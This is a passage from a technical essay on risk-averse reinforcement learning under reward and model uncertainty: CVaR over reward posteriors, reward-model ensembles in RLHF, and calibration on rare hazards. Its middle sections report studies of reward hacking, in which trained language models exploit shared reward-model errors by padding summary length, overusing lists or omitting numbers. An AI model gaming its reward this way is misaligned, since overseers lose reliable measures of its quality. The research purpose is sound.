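| RAIL | CVaR over episodes, one learned reward | 2.1 | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| Preference-based RL | Mean return, best-fitting reward | 28.4 | 16.8 | 2.6 |
| Bayesian REX | Mean return, averaged over the posterior | 13.5 | 94.5 | 1.6 |
| PG-BROIL | Mean and CVaR across the posterior | 1.7 | 102.0 | 8.4 |

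RAIL applies CVaR to the returns under a single learned reward, as in the worked example. It did poorly in both tasks, and it avoided the unfamiliar region mostly because it didn't go anywhere useful. However, RAIL also learns differently, by imitating the better demonstrations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the risk measure.

Bayesian REX is the cleaner baseline for PG-BROIL because both use the same posterior over reward functions. Adding CVaR across reward functions cut the time in the unfamiliar region from 13.5 steps to 1.7 without reducing the time at the target. The figures for the arm come from only three training runs and vary widely between episodes. The TrashBot results are for the best λ that Javed and colleagues tried.

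PG-BROIL could represent uncertainty about the region only because the researchers had given the region its own feature. Each reward function in the posterior was a weighted sum of two features for the arm and three for TrashBot. If the schoolyard shares its features with every other paved yard, all the sampled reward functions give it the same low cost, and the CVaR across them is as low as before.

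### Ensembles of reward models

Language-model developers use learned rewards in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns a score r for each response such that the probability of preferring response A to response B is

1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

A one-point lead in score corresponds to being preferred 73% of the time. The developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. After a while, the scores usually keep rising while the actual quality falls, which researchers call overoptimisation or reward hacking.

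Researchers have tried to limit overoptimization with ensembles of reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of this approach. A 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stood in for human judges and labelled responses to 46,000 prompts. In some runs, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human inconsistency. They trained five much smaller reward models, identical except for their random seeds, on these labels and combined the five scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

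The minimum of five equally weighted scores is their CVaR at level 0.2. But Coste and colleagues take the minimum separately for each response, so a different reward model can give the lowest score each time. BROIL is less pessimistic because it first computes a policy's mean return under each reward function, then focuses on the lowest of these means.

The simplest way to exploit a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. With clean labels and n up to 12,500, the ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single reward model. With flipped labels, the gain was up to about 75%. Taking the minimum of the ensemble's scores or penalising their variance showed no overoptimisation. Averaging the scores led to overoptimisation when labels were flipped, since one member that badly overrates a response can pull the average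 up.

With reinforcement learning, using the ensemble's minimum reward or penalising its variance reduced overoptimisation, but stopping it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. With a single reward model, that penalty had to be twenty times as large, which noticeably reduced performance. When the language model was trained on the ensemble's mean reward with clean labels, the ensemble's disagreement nearly tripled, so the language model was drifting towards responses on which the members differed.

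Coste and colleagues concluded that conservative ensembles practically eliminate overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling. In 2024, *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* reported similar gold scores from a design that uses less compute, with three output layers sharing one network.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using real human preferences. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on held-out data but often disagreed on the responses that best-of-n sampling selected. On two of the three tasks, two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different responses from the same 16 candidates more than half the time.

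An ensemble of reward models that differed in pretraining worked best. On a Reddit summarisation task, its best-of-n choices scored higher than the original model's output in 90% of cases, as measured by a larger reward model. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and 85.3% for a single reward model.

The same study then identified several kinds of exploitation that no ensemble prevented:

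- When the researchers trained an assistant for helpfulness, the share of answers in list form rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human preference data.
- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied longer passages from the source.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

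All the ensemble members gave these responses high scores, so neither taking the minimum score nor penalizing variance could discourage them. The members had extrapolated in the same wrong direction far from the training data.

The two studies' results may differ partly because they measured quality differently. Coste and colleagues compared their ensembles with a gold model, itself a language model trained on preferences. If the gold model also overrates long answers, its scores won't reveal that error. Eisenstein and colleagues saw a hint of this problem when a general-purpose language model detected more reward hacking than a judge trained on the same preference data as the ensemble.

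### What disagreement cannot measure

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put this failure in mathematical form. Suppose judge j's score is the true quality plus a shared error c plus an error uⱼ of its own, all independent of each other. With J judges, the error of their average score has variance

Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

while their expected disagreement is Var(u) × (J − 1)/J. The shared error appears only in the first formula.

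| Judges | Var(c) | Var(u) | Error variance of the average | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1.01 | 0.99 |

Judges within the first two ensembles disagree with each other equally, but the second ensemble's average has six times the error variance. Adding 95 judges to the second ensemble reduces that variance only slightly, because when half of each judge's error variance is shared, the average of any number of judges is less accurate than the average of two equally noisy independent judges.

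The scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. If five judges all give a response 9, its quality may be 9, or it may be 2 with every judge overrating it by 7. The scores are the same in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires a human check, an exact test of the answer, or some other outside measure. Afrin and Shihab add that a single noisy outside measure is not enough to estimate the shared error, because its own noise looks like an error that all the judges share. With two outside measures whose errors are independent, that noise cancels out on average.

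The shared error does more harm when the search covers more responses. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the highest of K responses' scores overstates that response's quality by at most √(2v log K) on average, where v is the error variance of the ensemble average. With K = 12,500, this bound is about 1.9 for the first ensemble in the table and 4.8 for the second.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It trained a language model on school mathematics problems, using the average opinion of four evaluators from different model families as the reward. Accuracy rose at first but fell with longer training, while the reward kept rising. This shows that evaluators from different developers can share errors that training then exploits. However, one of the four evaluators was the model in training, and averaging their scores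 is less cautious than taking the minimum, which might have delayed the decline.

The recent evidence therefore supports Eisenstein and colleagues, and it also suggests a limit on any posterior over reward functions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes reward hacking as decision-making under model misspecification. If every reward function the model can express is wrong about long answers, weighting them properly doesn't correct the mistake.

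No method of estimating a reward model's epistemic uncertainty is clearly best. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared two kinds of ensemble with two methods that require less computation, using language models of up to 32 billion parameters. The ranking changed with the dataset and the model's size, and starting from a network already trained as a reward model often mattered more than the choice of method. Larger models improved less than expected, which the paper attributes to overconfidence. *RewardUQ* tested the estimates only on recorded comparisons, so the ranking may not hold in reinforcement learning, where training pushes the language model to exploit the reward model's errors.

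### When people disagree

Human judgements add a second kind of uncertainty, because people may disagree about a response no matter how many of them a developer asks. This disagreement acts as aleatoric uncertainty in a reward model, and a single score can't distinguish it from epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose a reward model predicts that 50% of people would prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one. If it has no labels and treats every split of opinion as equally likely, the standard deviation of its estimate is 0.29. If 100 people have judged the pair and split evenly, the prediction is still 50%, but the standard deviation is 0.05. A few labels would greatly reduce the uncertainty in the first case, whereas the second prediction already reflects evidence that people are divided.

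When an agent is uncertain about a cost because it has too few labels, it should act cautiously while more are collected. When people disagree about the cost, more labels can't settle whose judgement should count, so someone has to decide. Suppose nine in ten residents see no harm in vans crossing a square and the remaining tenth put the cost at 100. The average cost is 10, but the CVaR over the worst tenth of judgements is 100. An agent that uses the average overrides the minority, while one that uses the CVaR gives the minority a veto.

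A developer who mistakes disagreement among annotators for ignorance will keep paying for labels on contested questions, much as an agent that seeks uncertainty keeps returning to a noisy road. If the developer instead mistakes ignorance for disagreement, they may treat an unexamined danger as a matter of taste.

*RewardUQ* groups common reward model designs by the kind of uncertainty they estimate. Ensembles and Bayesian output layers estimate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's ignorance. Models that output both a mean score and a variance capture aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the judgements. An ensemble of such models would provide both estimates, by the law of total variance.

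Estimating the first part requires labels that record how divided people were. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four datasets in which several people judged each comparison. A majority vote would discard this information, since six votes out of ten and ten out of ten produce the same label. Even the full vote counts don't determine the scale of the scores. If the scores are normally distributed, a gap of 1 between mean scores with a standard deviation of 2 predicts the same preference rate as a gap of 2 with a standard deviation of 4.

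Inconsistent labels also increase epistemic uncertainty, because each label carries less information. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, the ensemble members disagreed much more from the start when a quarter of the labels were wrong. High ensemble variance can therefore mean that labels are few or noisy. More labels would help in both cases, but more slowly if they are noisy.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, measures epistemic uncertainty during training by the disagreement among an ensemble of value estimates, and aleatoric uncertainty by the variability between annotators. The method reduces the reward when these uncertainties are high. With 10% to 30% artificial noise in the annotations, its safety violations stayed near zero, while those of the comparison methods rose almost in proportion to the noise.

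Random noise is the easy case, however, because it doesn't reflect anyone's opinion and averages out. Singha's method also combines the two signals into a single discount on the reward. An agent trained this way avoids both contested and unfamiliar actions, although labelling makes only the unfamiliar ones acceptable.

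## Whether the estimate of ignorance holds in rare states

An agent computes both the pooled and the nested risk measure from a set of plausible models. If that set leaves out a rare crash, or gives it too little weight, a dangerous road looks safe under either measure.

### Resampling a record without crashes

Many ensembles use the bootstrap, which trains each network on its own resample of the data, drawn with replacement. The networks' predictions therefore differ to the extent that they depend on which cases happened to be recorded.

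Suppose a new road has eight recorded trips, one of which ended in the ditch. Across bootstrap resamples, the share of trips ending in the ditch has a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.12, and about a third of the resamples contain no accident. If all eight trips had been safe, every resample would contain only safe trips and the standard deviation would be 0. The bootstrap would then show no uncertainty about the accident rate, even though eight safe trips are weak evidence that the road is safe.

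Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) point out in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that bootstrap sampling has no mechanism for uncertainty that doesn't come from the observed data. The networks may still disagree about the road, because they started from different random weights and extrapolate differently from other roads. But that disagreement carries no information about accidents, and it can disappear. If the agent has never received a reward, for example, bootstrapped networks may learn to predict zero everywhere.

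### Adding a random network to each member

Osband and colleagues' remedy is to give each ensemble member a second network that never trains, called a randomised prior function. The method works as follows:

1. Give each member its own noisy or resampled version of the data.
2. Draw a network with random weights for each member and freeze it.
3. Train a second network so that the sum of the two fits the data.
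4. Use the sum as that member's prediction.

In each ensemble member, the trained network learns to cancel out the frozen one where data are plentiful, so the members agree there. They keep some of their random differences where data are missing, because training doesn't remove them. Unlike critics that share a target, each member also trains on its own Bellman target, so disagreement about the value of the undriven road can spread back to the bridge before it.

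Adding frozen networks worked well for exploration. In one test, the agent moved through a grid where only one of 2ᴺ action sequences led to the reward and every step towards it carried a small penalty. Of three bootstrapped ensembles of 20 networks each, only the one with frozen networks scaled to large grids. In another test, the agent had to swing up a pole and balance it, and only the method with frozen networks ever achieved a positive return.

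In these tests, an agent needs at least one ensemble member that is too optimistic about an unfamiliar state to make it go there. A cautious agent needs a member that is pessimistic enough, which depends on the scale of the frozen networks' outputs. Suppose these outputs are normally distributed around 0 for the undriven road and the trained networks add nothing. With a standard deviation of 20, the lowest of ten predictions is about −31 on average. With a standard deviation of 60, it is about −92, close to the −90 for an accident. The developer chooses this scale, and no data from the road can correct it before someone drives there.

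The method gives an exact Bayesian posterior only for linear models with normally distributed noise of known variance and a normal prior. Suppose the unknown is a road's mean return, with a prior standard deviation of 20 and a noise variance of 475, as on the icy road. After eight trips, the posterior standard deviation is

1 / √(8/475 + 1/400) ≈ 7.2.

However, someone who estimated the noise from eight identical safe returns would get a variance of 0 and a posterior standard deviation of 0. Osband and colleagues' deep agents have the same problem because they use the bootstrap in place of normal noise. Frozen networks restore uncertainty about roads nobody has driven, but they restore much less about a road with a few safe trips, because all ensemble members can fit a return of 10 there.

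Osband and colleagues used random frozen networks in their experiments, which contained no knowledge of the task. They left open which prior functions suit deep reinforcement learning.

### A belief of 1% in an ensemble of ten

A good prior helps little if the ensemble is too small to represent the posterior. An equally weighted ensemble of ten networks can give a bad model a weight of 0% or 10%, but not 1%.

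Suppose the correct posterior gives weight 0.01 to a model in which every trip ends in the ditch and 0.99 to a model in which none does. The pooled CVaR at α = 0.1 is then 0. If the ten networks are independent draws from this posterior, about 90% of ensembles contain no bad model and give a CVaR of 10, while the rest contain at least one and give −90. Neither result matches the correct value of 0, and an ensemble would need about 300 networks for a 95% chance of including the bad model.

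Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, note that the computation needed for training usually limits deep ensembles to five to ten networks, and they expect these ensembles to systematically undersample improbable models. Setting a very low β in a nested measure can't make up for this, because the measure's most cautious value is the CVaR of the worst network in the ensemble.

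### How much the prior decides

For a single road, an agent can compute the posterior exactly instead of using an ensemble. A Beta(a, b) prior on the accident probability acts like a record of earlier trips, with a accidents and b safe trips, though a and b need not be whole numbers. After n safe trips, the agent's estimate of the chance of an accident on the next trip is a / (a + b + n).

The table shows what three priors imply after 98 safe trips. The last two columns use the worst 5% of outcomes and the van's usual returns.

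| Prior | Chance of an accident before any trip | After 98 safe trips | Accidents' share of the worst 5% | CVaR at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 50% | 1% | 20% | −10 |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 0.5% | 10% | 0 |
| Beta(0.01, 0.99) | 1% | 0.01% | 0.2% | 9.8 |

After the same 98 safe trips, the uniform prior and Beta(0.01, 0.99) give estimates of the chance of an accident that differ by a factor of a hundred. Even Beta(0.01, 0.99) and Beta(1, 99), which both start at 1%, end up a factor of fifty apart. Beta(0.01, 0.99) gives most of its weight to roads that are almost perfectly safe and a little to roads that are almost always dangerous, so a few safe trips nearly rule out danger. Beta(1, 99) allows for many roads with an accident rate near 1%, which 98 safe trips can't rule out.

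If the next trip ends in an accident, the three estimates become 2%, 1% and 1%. A single recorded accident therefore makes the choice of prior far less important, but the states that matter most here have no recorded accidents.

A credal set needs a cut-off instead of a prior, and the data don't determine the cut-off either. After 98 safe trips, the highest accident probability in the set is 1.9% with a cut-off of 0.15 and 3.0% with a cut-off of 0.05. These bounds are much closer together than the estimates from the three priors.

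Priors can also correct the bootstrap directly. A Dirichlet process prior mixes the recorded outcomes with a base distribution chosen in advance, so an accident stays possible if the base distribution includes one. For a road with only two outcomes, this gives the same Beta calculation as in the table. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) applies such priors to deep reinforcement learning. The developer still has to choose the base distribution and its weight.

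### Why training alone does not teach doubt

Some networks predict their own epistemic uncertainty by outputting a distribution over possible accident probabilities instead of a single probability. This distribution should be wide when data are scarce, but *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) shows that minimising an ordinary prediction loss doesn't make it so.

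Suppose the output distribution has mean m and variance v, and y is 1 after an accident and 0 after a safe trip. The average squared loss over the distribution is

(m − y)² + v.

Any spread adds v to the loss, regardless of the number of trips. The loss is therefore lowest when v is zero and m equals the recorded accident rate, so the network's estimate shows the same certainty after eight trips as after eight thousand.

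More fundamentally, no data exist to train the spread on. Each trip shows whether an accident happened, and many trips show how often accidents happen, but a road's true accident probability is a single number, so there is no distribution to learn from. Bengs and colleagues conclude that a method for learning epistemic uncertainty has to be Bayesian and start from a prior. Adding a penalty for departing from a prior distribution can make the Bayesian posterior minimise the loss, but the result then depends on that prior, as in the table.

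### Tests on reinforcement learning agents

*Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* sets four criteria for agents that estimate both kinds of uncertainty:

- Epistemic uncertainty should fall as the agent trains longer in the same environment.
- An agent that explores by sampling from its epistemic uncertainty should learn faster than one that samples from its aleatoric uncertainty.
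- Epistemic uncertainty should be higher in environments very different from the training environment.
- Sampling from epistemic uncertainty should also lead to better results in modified environments.

Charpentier and colleagues added four methods of estimating uncertainty to an ordinary deep Q-network and trained each five times on CartPole, Acrobot and LunarLander. The first was an ensemble, and the second was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a single network to get varying predictions. The third, deep kernel learning, puts a Gaussian process on top of a network's features and doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The fourth, PostNet, estimates how densely the training data cover a state's features and combines this with a fixed prior.

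Only PostNet's epistemic uncertainty fell during training. For the other methods, it rose or did not settle. One possible reason is that returns in CartPole grow as the agent improves, which would also increase the absolute differences between networks. This is still a problem for an agent that uses these differences as a penalty, because the agent becomes more cautious about states it has visited more often.

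The researchers tested whether the methods could recognise unfamiliar states by replacing the agent's observations with random noise. PostNet and deep kernel learning recognised these states very well, while the ensemble and dropout did poorly. All three methods that separate the two uncertainties learned faster when they used epistemic uncertainty to guide exploration, so even the ensemble's imperfect estimate helped.

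Random noise is an easy test because it is unlike anything in the training data. An icy road looks much like a wet one, and a method based on the density of training data may treat them as the same. The ensemble failed even on random noise, which suggests it may also perform poorly on rare hazards. PostNet passed, but the study did not measure whether its uncertainty was the right size for computing tail risk.

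### Whether the two estimates measure different things

The largest comparison comes from image classification. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) reimplemented nineteen methods and applied the entropy version of the split to the twelve that output a distribution over predictions. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the rank correlation between the epistemic and aleatoric estimates was at least 0.78 for all twelve, meaning the two estimates ranked the images in a similar order.

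Some correlation between estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They found a correlation of only 0.15 when they paired an ordinary classifier's uncertainty with the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training data. However, this method was tuned on the same mild image corruptions it was tested on, and its advantage disappeared when the corruptions became slightly stronger. Separate estimates are therefore possible, but the best pair in this study depended on knowing in advance what the unfamiliar images would look like.

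Wimmer and colleagues object to the split on theoretical grounds. Suppose a driver knows nothing about a road and considers every accident probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. The entropy split gives 0.28 bits of ignorance and 0.72 bits of chance. For a driver who knows that the road is either always safe or always dangerous, with equal odds, it gives 1 bit of ignorance and no chance, even though this driver knows more. Likewise, the variance split attributes a third of the variance to ignorance in the first case and all of it in the second. They conclude that the entropy measure captures conflict between the plausible models more than lack of knowledge.

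In the measure's defense, it correctly gives the expected information about the model from one more observation, and a single trip does remove all of the second driver's uncertainty. It is misleading only when someone reads it as the amount the agent doesn't know.

This misreading can be severe for rare accidents. On the road with a uniform prior and 98 safe trips, no accident has been recorded, so the predicted 1% chance of one comes entirely from not knowing the road. Yet the variance split attributes only 1% of the variance to ignorance and 99% to chance. Across the posterior, the standard deviation of the mean return is about 1, while that of the CVaR at α = 0.05 is about 19. An agent that measures its uncertainty by the spread of the mean return would therefore greatly underestimate its uncertainty about the tail.

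Wimmer and colleagues found related problems when they trained ensembles of ten networks on growing shares of two image collections. The estimate of ignorance was quite low even when the ensembles had little data and poor accuracy. In three of four cases, the estimate of chance started high and fell as data were added, although the images' real ambiguity hadn't changed. A different method, which fits a normal distribution around one trained network's weights, behaved closer to expectations on one of the collections.

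These results matter most for agents that use the two estimates separately, such as UA-DQN. Pooled and nested CVaR don't depend on the split between the two estimates, but both still need a set of models with suitable weights.

*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) notes the objection and still calls the entropy split arguably the most common approach.

### Noise in the ensemble's spread

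Evidence from reinforcement learning also shows that an ensemble's spread responds to randomness. In *Ensemble-MIX*, Danino and Shimkin (2025) trained several agents together in a hunting game. When they made the agents' actions more random, the variance across critics rose by 44%.

Part of this increase may be justified. If the noise's standard deviation doubles, an agent needs four times as much data to estimate a mean with the same precision. More random actions also take the agents to states they know less well. But the larger spread was a poor guide to exploration. On all four tasks in a comparison, agents that used variance to guide exploration scored lower than agents with the same ensemble that did not, for example 0.82 against 0.88 on one battle map.

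Danino and Shimkin instead use the kurtosis of the critics' predictions, which is high when a few critics differ strongly from the rest. It rose by only 3.9% when they added noise, and agents that used it to explore scored 0.96 on the same map. If nine critics predict 10 and one predicts −90, the kurtosis is 8.1, whereas an even split gives 1. This sensitivity to a single outlier looks useful for rare hazards. However, kurtosis ignores the size of the difference, so it would also be 8.1 if the outlier were 9.9. An agent can therefore use it to decide where to explore, but not to estimate how large a loss to expect.

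### Measuring distance from the data

Löhr and colleagues address the weaknesses of ensembles by basing the credal set on the number of similar training examples. When they tested this method on increasingly corrupted images of blood cells, their credal sets widened substantially as accuracy fell, while the ensemble-based sets barely widened.

Löhr and colleagues also tested whether each method gives more uncertainty to images from an unfamiliar collection than to images like those it trained on. For a similar-looking collection, their method gave the unfamiliar image in a random pair the higher uncertainty 93.1% of the time, compared with 91.8% for the best competing methods. The improvement is small, and they mention a 2025 critique by Li and colleagues that questions whether such tests should be used at all. An ensemble's uncertainty is about which label is right, and a network can be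 rightly confident about the label of an unusual image.

An agent would make the equivalent mistake if it avoided a road because its surface was a new colour. The method can also miss black ice if its features don't distinguish the ice from dry asphalt. Löhr and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the quality of these features.

### Three ways to miss a hazard

An agent can underestimate a hazard for three reasons, and combining the two kinds of uncertainty fully addresses only one of them.

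A hazard may be known to be possible but unmeasured, like an accident on a road nobody has driven. A combined objective can help here because its models or credal set can include the accident, which keeps the agent cautious until enough safe trips accumulate. The prior or the cut-off determines how cautious it is.

The hazard may lie outside the model class, where none of the agent's models can describe it. Suppose one day in ten is foggy, and accidents happen on half of foggy trips and never in clear weather. If every model assumes the same accident rate for all days, an agent that has seen fifty accidents in a thousand trips estimates the rate at 5%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. On a foggy day, the pooled CVaR at α = 0.1 is still about −40, and the nested CVaR with both levels at 0.1 is about −52, but the true value is −90. More data would only make the agent more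 certain of 5%. Changing the risk levels doesn't reliably fix this, because it only reweights models that all ignore the fog. Wimmer and colleagues describe such misspecification as an additional source of epistemic uncertainty that is hard to formalise and that researchers often leave out.

The networks may also agree on a wrong answer even though they could represent the right one, as when all the reward models in an ensemble overrated long answers. No choice of risk levels helps then either. Frozen random networks can break such agreement where data are missing, and a count of similar examples can flag the road even when the critics agree. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* measures the distance to the training target, which can reveal a shared error where the agent has data. But a rare state may have no transition to compare with, and the target may itself be wrong because it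 includes the networks' own prediction for the next state.

For the last two problems, an agent needs safeguards outside its own models, such as a limit on unfamiliar actions or a person who checks its plans. Even these work only if someone or something recognises that the situation is unusual.

### What too much caution costs

A developer could choose a very pessimistic prior to be safe, but the agent may then need many more safe trips before it accepts a new road. Suppose a detour always returns 3 and the agent uses the CVaR at α = 0.05. The agent accepts the new road after 284 safe trips with a uniform prior, but after two with a Beta(0.01, 0.99) prior.

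If the road is perfectly safe, the agent with the uniform prior gives up 7 points on every trip until others have supplied those 284 records. If the road has a true accident rate of 1%, its CVaR is −10, and the agent with the other prior will usually accept it far too early, since two trips pass without an accident 98% of the time. The cautious choice also depends on the detour being well documented, because the agent can be uncertain about the detour too.

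Özalp (2026), in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, argues that an agent in training shouldn't be pessimistic about epistemic uncertainty, because it needs to visit unfamiliar states to learn about them. His algorithm uses a single critic and subtracts a multiple of the predicted one-step standard deviation from the value. He reports results competitive with leading methods, with less computation. He calls the uncertainty it measures aleatoric, but he includes variability caused by the changing policy and critic errors, which is present even in deterministic environments. His argument applies where mistakes do little harm and the agent can collect more data.

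### Calibration on rare events

To find out which prior is closer to the truth, we have to compare predictions with outcomes. An agent is calibrated if accidents happen in about 1% of the cases where it predicts 1%. The rarer the accident, the more data this check requires. Rejecting a rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 trips without an accident, and rejecting a rate of 0.01% takes about 30,000. Estimating a rate to within 20% requires about a hundred accidents, which means roughly 10,000 trips at a rate of 1% and a million at 0.01%.

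A rarely visited state provides too few trips to test on its own, so a tester has to pool many states with similar predictions. Errors in opposite directions can then cancel out, and the agent may look calibrated even though it underestimates the accident risk on every icy road and overestimates it on every dry one. Testers would need to check groups of states separately, with enough accidents in each group.

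A random sample held back from the training data is not enough to test the estimate of ignorance in rare states, because it tends to have the same gaps. Löhr and colleagues, for example, use held-out data to check that the fraction of losses above their threshold is about α. If a hazard occurs in one case in a thousand, a sample of 300 held-out cases has a 74% chance of not including it. A stricter test would exclude every trip with a given hazard, such as fog, from training and then measure how well the agent's predictions hold on those trips.

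The test should also include the states that the agent's planner chooses, since a planner is more likely to choose a road if its accidents are missing from the data. Restarting a simulator many times from those states, as Prasad did for video games, would provide enough outcomes, but only for hazards built into the simulator.

Even a large test with only one trip per road can't check the division between chance and ignorance. Suppose that either one road in a hundred causes an accident on every trip, or every road has a 1% accident rate. In both cases, a first trip on a random road ends in an accident 1% of the time. Two trips on the same road both end in an accident 1% of the time in the first case and 0.01% of the time in the second. A tester would therefore need repeated outcomes from the same rare states to verify a nested measure.
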